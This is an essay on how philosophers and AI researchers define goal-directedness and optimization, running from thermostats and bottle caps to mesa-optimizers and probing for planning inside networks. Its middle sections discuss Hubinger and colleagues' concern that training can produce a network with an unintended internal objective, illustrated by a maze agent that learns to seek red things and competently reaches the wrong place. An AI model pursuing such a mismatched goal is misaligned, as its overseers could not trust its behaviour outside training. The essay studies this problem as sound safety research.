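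Flint's definition already covers what would happen from other starting states, so a float valve in a full cistern counts even if nobody ever flushes. The definition therefore handles systems that never get a chance to act, but not systems that get every chance and keep missing their target. A losing Go player is a more important example of the second kind than a wobbling thermostat.

### Richard Taylor's objections

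The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a static object behaves whenever the things around it move. A bottle cap on a shelf would therefore be behaving each time somebody walked past. He also remarked that the 1943 essay leaves "correlation" undefined, and that the word ordinarily means only that two things are related in some way. On that reading, a stone that has rolled down a hill has reached a definite correlation with the hill.

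In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with some exasperation that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to nearly everything in their essay. Taylor's remark about static objects barely weakens their definition, which also requires purposeful behaviour to be active and directed to a goal. His point about correlation, an early version of the worry about trivial targets, matters more.

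Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. In a second paper he explained purpose through desires and beliefs, using "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. This account would exclude the thermostat unless someone was willing to attribute beliefs to it.

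A convergence-based definition addresses part of this. We can find the depth the cistern tends toward by scooping out water and watching where the level settles, and that depth would be the same if nobody had ever wanted a full cistern. The stone, by contrast, doesn't roll back to its resting place if someone carries it over the next hill. But the scooping test shows only that the cistern has a stable target, and Taylor would probably have denied that a stable target is a purpose.

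### Nagel's conditions

In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel looked for conditions that would include a thermostat but leave out a ball in a bowl. Bedau and Tugby both describe his first two conditions. A system's behaviour is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if, within limits, it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. These two conditions are close to Flint's definition, with plasticity in place of the large basin and persistence in place of robustness to perturbations.

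Nagel saw that these conditions apply to nearly everything that settles into equilibrium, and thought that such a broad concept would be superfluous. He therefore added a third condition, that the variables controlling the system must be *independent*. Within limits, each can have any value at a given moment, regardless of the values of the others.

The capped bottle is neither plastic nor persistent, since water that gets out stays out.

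The funnel, like the marble in the bowl, shows plasticity and persistence. It fails the independence condition, at least on a natural reading, because a grain's position and the slope under it determine the force that moves the grain back toward the centre, and there is no separate variable that could have been different.

A thermostat seems to pass all three. The boiler's state depends on the room temperature only because a wire connects the boiler to the thermostat. If someone cuts the wire, the boiler can be on or off at any temperature. Nagel's example is the governor that James Watt invented in 1788 to keep steam engines at a steady speed. Two metal balls on arms swing outward as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If the governor isn't connected to the engine, the arms can be at any spread at any engine speed.

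Bedau argues that no version of the third condition works. He considers several readings and finds a counterexample to each.

| What has to be independent | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | Includes a pendulum on a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the temperature |
| Two forces that restore the system | Includes a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath |
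| Two restoring forces that work together | Excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep the water in the blood at about 90% |
| The disturbing forces and the restoring forces | Excludes most goal-directed systems, which work by balancing the two |
| The same, ignoring any balance that the system itself creates | Includes a marble in a bowl, since smashing the bowl ends the balance |

He adds that a longer and less direct chain of causes makes no difference. A pendulum would still be only a pendulum if it hung from a balloon, swung over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and changed its length with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

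The last row of the table matters most because it describes Nagel's final position, and Bedau's objection to that position seems too quick. Smashing the bowl destroys whatever was pushing the marble back, but after the thermostat's wire is cut, the sensor still responds to the temperature and someone could still switch on the boiler by hand. We could therefore require that the part that registers an error can be disconnected from the part that corrects it, leaving both working. The float valve meets this requirement, since an unhooked float still goes up and down and a person can still open the valve. The marble, the funnel and all the pendulums in the table fail it. The self-closing door also fails, because opening the door stretches its spring.

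If this repair works, it distinguishes a ball in a valley from the square-root program, which many people would want and Flint's definition doesn't do. In the program, a programmer could disconnect the calculation of the slope from the step that changes the guess. But the repair requires dividing the system into working parts, which isn't always possible, and it is hard to say how anyone would make a similar disconnection in a tree.

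Bedau thinks goal-directedness also requires value. A marble returning to the bottom of a bowl usually does nobody any good, whereas a steam engine's steady speed benefits the people who use it. If a creature had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it balance, the same motion would be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau distinguishes value from interest, since caring whether a marble returns to the bottom doesn't make it goal-directed, and an undiscovered organism can have goals that interest nobody.

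This would exclude some of the systems that Filan worried about. A controller that kept steering events toward an outcome that benefited no one would have no goal on Bedau's account, unless it had interests of its own, but people would have just as much reason to stop it.

### Measuring a valve and a bacterium

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) postpone the search for necessary and sufficient conditions and measure persistence and plasticity instead. They measure persistence as how much more likely than chance something is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity as how much the path lengthens as the starting distance increases, compared with the increase for something that heads straight for the goal. Plasticity is perfect if starting 1 mm farther away adds 1 mm to the path, and lower if it adds 4 mm on average.

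They applied both measures to *E. coli* bacteria moving toward a chemical that attracts them and to a person following a heat gradient. The two properties were partly independent, which suggests to them that goal-directedness combines at least two things. They also say it comes in degrees, as Flint says of optimization, and can change with circumstances. The float valve illustrates the last point, because it works below its mark and does nothing above it.

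Lee and McShea designed the measures mainly for things that move around in space, but they say the measures also apply to other quantities, such as the temperature of a house with heating and cooling. Surprisingly, the cistern's valve should get the best possible result on both measures, because while the water is below the mark, it always rises toward the mark and never takes a longer route than necessary. A bacterium should do worse because it wanders and currents knock it about.

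This would be a poor reason to call the valve more goal-directed than the bacterium, because the water can only go up or down, while the bacterium has to find its way through a liquid in which most directions are wrong. Lee and McShea warn that their numbers can't be used to establish whether something is goal-directed, and they set no threshold. The measures are more useful for comparing two bacteria, or two valves, that face the same task.

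## An image classifier that was optimized but may not optimize

Lee and McShea's measures depend on watching what a valve or a bacterium does. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it physically runs, and not on its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold the water in.

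Hubinger and colleagues also think that image classifiers, though produced by optimization, don't in general optimize anything themselves. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat". Its labels depend on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes the weights step by step to make wrong labels less common, so it searches through possible weights much as the designer searched through possible tools.

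Hubinger explained on AXRP why he looks inside networks. Two networks can behave identically throughout training even though one searches for ways to achieve an objective and the other follows *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. In a new situation they may behave very differently. He also wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. That requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside, because when several networks do equally well, the training method still favours some over others based on how they work internally.

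The 2019 paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, policies, strategies or similar things for those that score high on some objective function. The objective function must be "explicitly represented within the system", so an observer can't supply it afterwards.

### Cap, thermostat and tree

The cap fails this definition easily, since it has no options, no search and no objective inside it.

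An ordinary thermostat has a target, its setting, but it doesn't predict what would happen if it switched the boiler on or left it off. Suppose another thermostat predicts the temperature ten minutes ahead, once with the boiler on and once with it off, and chooses the option that brings the temperature closer to 20°. In a room at 19°, the predictions might be 19.5° and 18.8°, so it switches the boiler on. Only the predictive thermostat would be an optimizer, even if the two switched their boilers at the same moments all winter.

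On AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger about thermostats. Hubinger called the thermostat "a little bit of an edge case" because it is so simple. He still accepted it as an example of something that seems from its behaviour to have an objective but may have none inside.

The tree doesn't count as an optimizer either. Hubinger and colleagues write that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. A commenter on their paper, following Dennett, disagreed, arguing that describing a tree as trying to soak up sunlight is useful and predicts what it will do, whether the tree did the computation or evolution did it beforehand. This seems right for predicting a tree's behavior, except in conditions that its ancestors never met. In those conditions, it matters a great deal where the computation took place, because evolution can't redo its part for a single tree.

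The definition also works for the liver and the Go player. A liver is not an optimizer, since it compares no options. The player does compare options, so he is an optimizer regardless of who is standing behind him or whether he wins.

### What a thing is for and what it pursues

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's *purpose*, which is what it is optimized to do, from its *goal*, which is what it optimizes for, if anything. All AI systems have a purpose, but that doesn't settle whether any of them has a goal.

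Philosophers have a well-developed account of purposes in this sense. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have them because they pump blood, so only pumping is a function. Similarly, a bottle cap seals the bottle and makes it slightly heavier, but people put caps on bottles to seal them, so sealing is the function.

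This account gives sensible answers in the cases that caused trouble for "downstream from an optimizer". A stone that happens to roll into the neck of a bottle isn't there because it seals the bottle, so sealing is not its function. The earth's crust isn't there because of Holiday Inns. Filan's liver raises his income, but people had livers long before anyone had an income, so earning money is not the liver's function.

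A thing's function, in Wright's sense, depends on its history. Nothing inside the thing has to represent the effect or work toward it, so a bottle cap can have a function without having a goal. The same is true of a classifier. Its weights have their present values because those values gave correct labels in training, so its function is to label images, whatever goes on inside it.

When something has both a function and a goal, the two may not match. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. Training would reward a network that searched for routes to red things just as much as one that searched for routes to doors. Either network's function is to reach doors, because reaching doors earned the reward. But in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the network that searches for red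 things would navigate competently to the wrong place. Filan feared this mismatch in a controller. A bottle cap can't have it because a cap has no goal.

### Whether the objective has to be written down

An observer can always invent an objective that a system maximizes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes an objective that equals 1 if it behaves like a bottle cap and 0 otherwise. They consider this neither interesting nor useful to know. Requiring an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly rules out such invented objectives, but it also excludes some processes that clearly optimize.

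A commenter in a later forum discussion gave an example that takes one line of code. The line replaces a number y with

y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2),

and a computer that runs it repeatedly brings y closer to 1/√x. If x is 4 and y starts at 0.3, y goes to 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and then almost exactly 0.5, which is the right answer. The program is minimizing the distance between x and 1/y², yet that distance appears nowhere in the code. The programmer worked out the best way to reduce it in advance and wrote down only the resulting step.

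The commenter suggested a looser requirement, that the objective should be fairly easy to work out by inspecting how the process works, without first running it to see where it ends up. This would admit the line of code and still exclude the cap's invented objective. But whether the objective is easy enough to work out depends on the inspector's skill, and Filan hoped for a definition that would not depend on the observer.

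Finding a represented objective inside a network isn't enough to establish what the network optimizes for, since we also have to find out what the rest of the network does with that objective. On AXRP, Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and another called "my_maximizer" holds a function that *minimizes* whatever it receives. The program therefore finds the shortest path, although its variable names suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the one written down. He added that an inspector whose tools showed the variable names but not the implementation would reach the wrong conclusion.

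### Whether a classifier searches

The word "search" is at least as hard to apply. One disputed case is a DQN agent, a game-playing program. Its network estimates the future score for each available action, and the program takes the action with the highest estimate. The commenter who defended the tree thought that a trained DQN agent involves no active search. A co-author of the 2019 paper replied that picking the highest estimate is at least "rudimentary optimisation", but admitted to being quite confused about whether it should count.

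A typical image classifier ends with the same step as the DQN agent. If there are 1,000 possible labels, it computes a number for each and returns the label with the largest. If the DQN agent is searching through its actions, the classifier seems to be searching through its labels. It would then count as an optimizer, although Hubinger and colleagues use it as an example of a non-optimizer.

The definition allows any objective function and includes outputs among the things a system can search through, so the classifier can't be excluded just because its numbers estimate how well a label fits the picture, while the agent's estimate how much reward an action will bring. It seems better to exclude the classifier because picking the largest of 1,000 finished numbers is too small a job to count as search, since the network does nearly all the computation in producing them. This reason also excludes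 the DQN agent. It requires someone to decide how much of the computation the comparison must account for, and the definition gives no threshold.

The one-step program that minimizes convex functions is a clearer false negative. It never considers a second candidate, so under a strict reading it isn't an optimizer, even though a slower program that tries a thousand values of x and keeps the best one is.

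A lookup table is harder to judge. Someone could run a maze-solving program on every possible maze, record its answers, and build a new program that only looks them up. The new program would give the same answers without searching. Hubinger explained on AXRP that such a table is faster than search but far larger. A grid of 100 squares, each either open or a wall, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) layouts, so nobody could store the table, but a search program takes only a page of code.

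Filan asked whether "mesa-optimizer" was the right category, since a lookup table that reproduced a dangerous optimizer's choices would be just as dangerous. Hubinger replied that training would be very unlikely to produce such a table, because it would have to store suitable answers even for situations that never came up in training. This is a good reason not to worry much about complete tables, but it doesn't fully answer Filan, because a network can combine many partial rules without doing a search or storing every answer.

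Hubinger's example of this is OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. He guessed that they relied mostly on heuristics and did little search, so they probably had no coherent internal objective, even though they clearly behaved as if they wanted to win. If he was right, an inspector who looked only for search would have reported that OpenAI Five was not an optimizer, despite its skill at winning games.

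Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say their real worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they only assume search is a good sign of such an objective. They consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

The commenter who defended the tree doubted that looking inside would help with prediction. An agent might plan with a learned model of its world that is accurate only in situations like those in training. In other situations, its internal objective would be a poor guide to its behavior, while an agent that doesn't search might still behave sensibly. The author who replied agreed that the model could be faulty but thought this was a reason to look inside. If we know that a system evaluates outcomes and acts on the evaluation, we know where it could break, for instance at the link between the evaluation and the world,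 but we can't tell when it will stop behaving as though it had an objective if past behavior is all we know. This reply seems right for an inspector, who mostly cares about situations that haven't happened yet.

### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* proposes defining agents, without the word "search", as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Its example of a non-agent, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, is very similar to the bottle cap. The rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

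Its example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it goes where it chose with probability p and slips the other way with probability 1 − p. The cheese is on the right with probability q and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 0.70. An experimenter can then change either number and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

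| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left when the cheese moves, or when the floor becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. If the experimenter then hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the slippery floor. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The test can therefore identify an objective as well as an agent. The paper proves that its procedure gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose what is best for them.

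Suppose a factory starts filling its bottles with something that ferments, so that sealed bottles burst and lose their contents. The caps already in the warehouse would seal the new bottles as tightly as the old ones, so a finished cap fails the test.

A finished thermostat also fails if someone replaces the heater with a device that cools the room, because it keeps switching the device on as the room gets colder. This is a different kind of change from the perturbations in Flint's definition. If someone opens a window, the room's temperature changes and the thermostat corrects it. Replacing the heater changes the effect of the thermostat's signal, which the thermostat cannot detect.

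However, the paper adds that if the designers had known about the cooling device, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* therefore counts as an agent. So does the cap together with its designer, by the same reasoning, because the designer would have put a vent in the cap if sealed bottles burst. The rock in the pipe would still not count as an agent, because whatever put it there would have done so regardless of its effect on the water.

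The extended test separates designed things from accidental ones in nearly the same way as Wright's account. A cap has the function of sealing because its sealing explains why it is there. The cap and its designer pass the test because the cap would have been different if sealing had had a different effect. Anything that passes the extended test therefore has a function, but we still don't know whether the cap itself has a goal. Here, all of the adapting clearly happens in the designer.

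The paper acknowledges that its results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a real decision but includes something the decision directly affects, the procedure labels the effect as a decision. Suppose a model contains only the shape of the bottle cap and the amount of water in the bottle, and the designer, who is not in the model, may respond to changes. The cap's shape then appears to be a decision by an agent that values water. If the modeller adds the designer's choice as a variable, the procedure labels that choice as the decision and the shape as one of its effects.

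Trained networks raise the same issue. Suppose the people who label the training pictures decide that foxes should count as dogs. A finished classifier with fixed weights would still call them foxes, but retraining would produce a classifier that called them dogs. *Discovering Agents* therefore treats the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, and says that the finished network generally isn't one. The paper considers it an insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This insight is less helpful to Filan's inspector, because every successfully trained network passes the extended test, just as every one is "downstream from an optimizer".

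"Generally" allows for exceptions. On AXRP, Hubinger mentioned RL², which OpenAI trained on many environments so that it would learn how to learn. A network like this can learn during use what its actions do, so it might pass the test by itself, with its weights fixed. A network that plans well but assumes fixed rules would fail the test, although it could meet the search-based definition.

### What researchers have found inside networks

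Filan wrote in a later review of his own post that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed a definition that people could use to tell from a controller's mechanism whether it was an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns mechanism, but in 2021 nobody could apply it to most trained networks. When Filan asked on AXRP how many of them were mesa-optimizers, Hubinger guessed that most were not, but said he had no idea because researchers couldn't look inside a network well enough to see whether it was searching.

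The best evidence since then comes from the network that plays Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined it with *probes*, small separate models trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. The probes revealed plans forming square by square, and some of the plans' mistakes looked like variations the network was still evaluating. The paper calls its evidence only "suggestive" of search, which is reasonable because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

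Taufeeque and colleagues addressed this by altering the plan channels directly to try to change the network's next action. They succeeded in 88.1% of cases when they altered the channels for box and agent movements. They also wiped equal numbers of plan and non-plan channels, to check that wiping plan channels didn't do more damage simply because there were more of them. Wiping 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 41.3%, about four times the effect of wiping the 37 channels that hold no plans.

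The network also appears to compare options. When two routes for a box are equally good, both are active at first, and then connections between the channels let the slightly stronger route suppress the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut those connections, both routes stayed active. Another sign is that this type of network does better with extra time. Showing it the opening position ten times before it moves raises its success rate by 4.7%.

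This nearly meets the search-based definition. The options are routes, and the strength of a channel's activity works like a score. But the preference for short routes, which is part of the objective, isn't represented anywhere. The channels include no penalty for extra steps. The network usually takes a short route because the mechanism extends every route at the same speed, so the short one connects the box to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes. An inspector who insisted on an explicitly represented objective would have overlooked this preference, just as with the line of code for 1/√x.

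*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar finding in chess, where researchers could read the best next moves up to three ply ahead from inside the Leela Chess Zero network (a ply is one move by one player). It describes the chess and Sokoban results as specific to their tasks and covering only a limited number of moves ahead.

Language models are a harder case, partly because it is easy to mistake predictability for planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs from its present state, but the model has no need to plan. They therefore say that a model plans a word only if it represents that word internally in advance, and that representation causes it both to produce the word later and to choose earlier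 words that lead up to it.

The test used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to represent "accountant" already to choose "an" over the more common "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

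Hanna and Ameisen then looked for internal features that represented the planned word. When they switched these features off, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to do so. When they made the features five times as strong in models that had failed, "an" became much more likely. Strengthening random features did not have this effect. This plan reaches only one word ahead, and the models did much less planning over longer distances. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by giving them the first lines of 985 rhyming couplets. The larger models completed more than half of the couplets with a correct rhyme, and often identified the rhyme in advance, but they seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it.

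Planning in this sense also doesn't require search. The experiment shows that "accountant" influences the choice of "an", but not that the model compared "accountant" with other words or scored them. A model could meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions by recalling one suitable word and choosing the preceding words to fit it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on three language models as they processed ordinary text, to predict later *tokens* (words or parts of words). Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did about as well as guessing from how common each token is, whichever layer of the network they read. Researchers therefore won't find signs of planning in every network they probe, which makes the positive results on particular tasks more convincing.

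*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can find a path through a graph using depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up. A transformer with k layers can do this while looking 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 3 steps with four layers, 9 with six and 129 with ten. Ordinary training can reach this solution if the training data spell out suitable steps of reasoning. This fits Hubinger's guess on AXRP that depth would make search easier to learn, but the result concerns a carefully arranged task and doesn't show that networks trained in the usual way find the same solution.

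None of these experiments examined an image classifier, so the claim that classifiers don't optimize still rests mostly on how little search would seem to help them. Filan's statement also remains largely true. Researchers can check whether a mechanism meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but they have to run the model on one prompt at a time, and the conditions define planning a word, not optimizing. Taufeeque and colleagues came closer to what Filan wanted, because they found the route-extending machinery in the network's weights, which are the same for every puzzle. But they inspected all 96 channels by hand and still couldn't say what 21 of them do.
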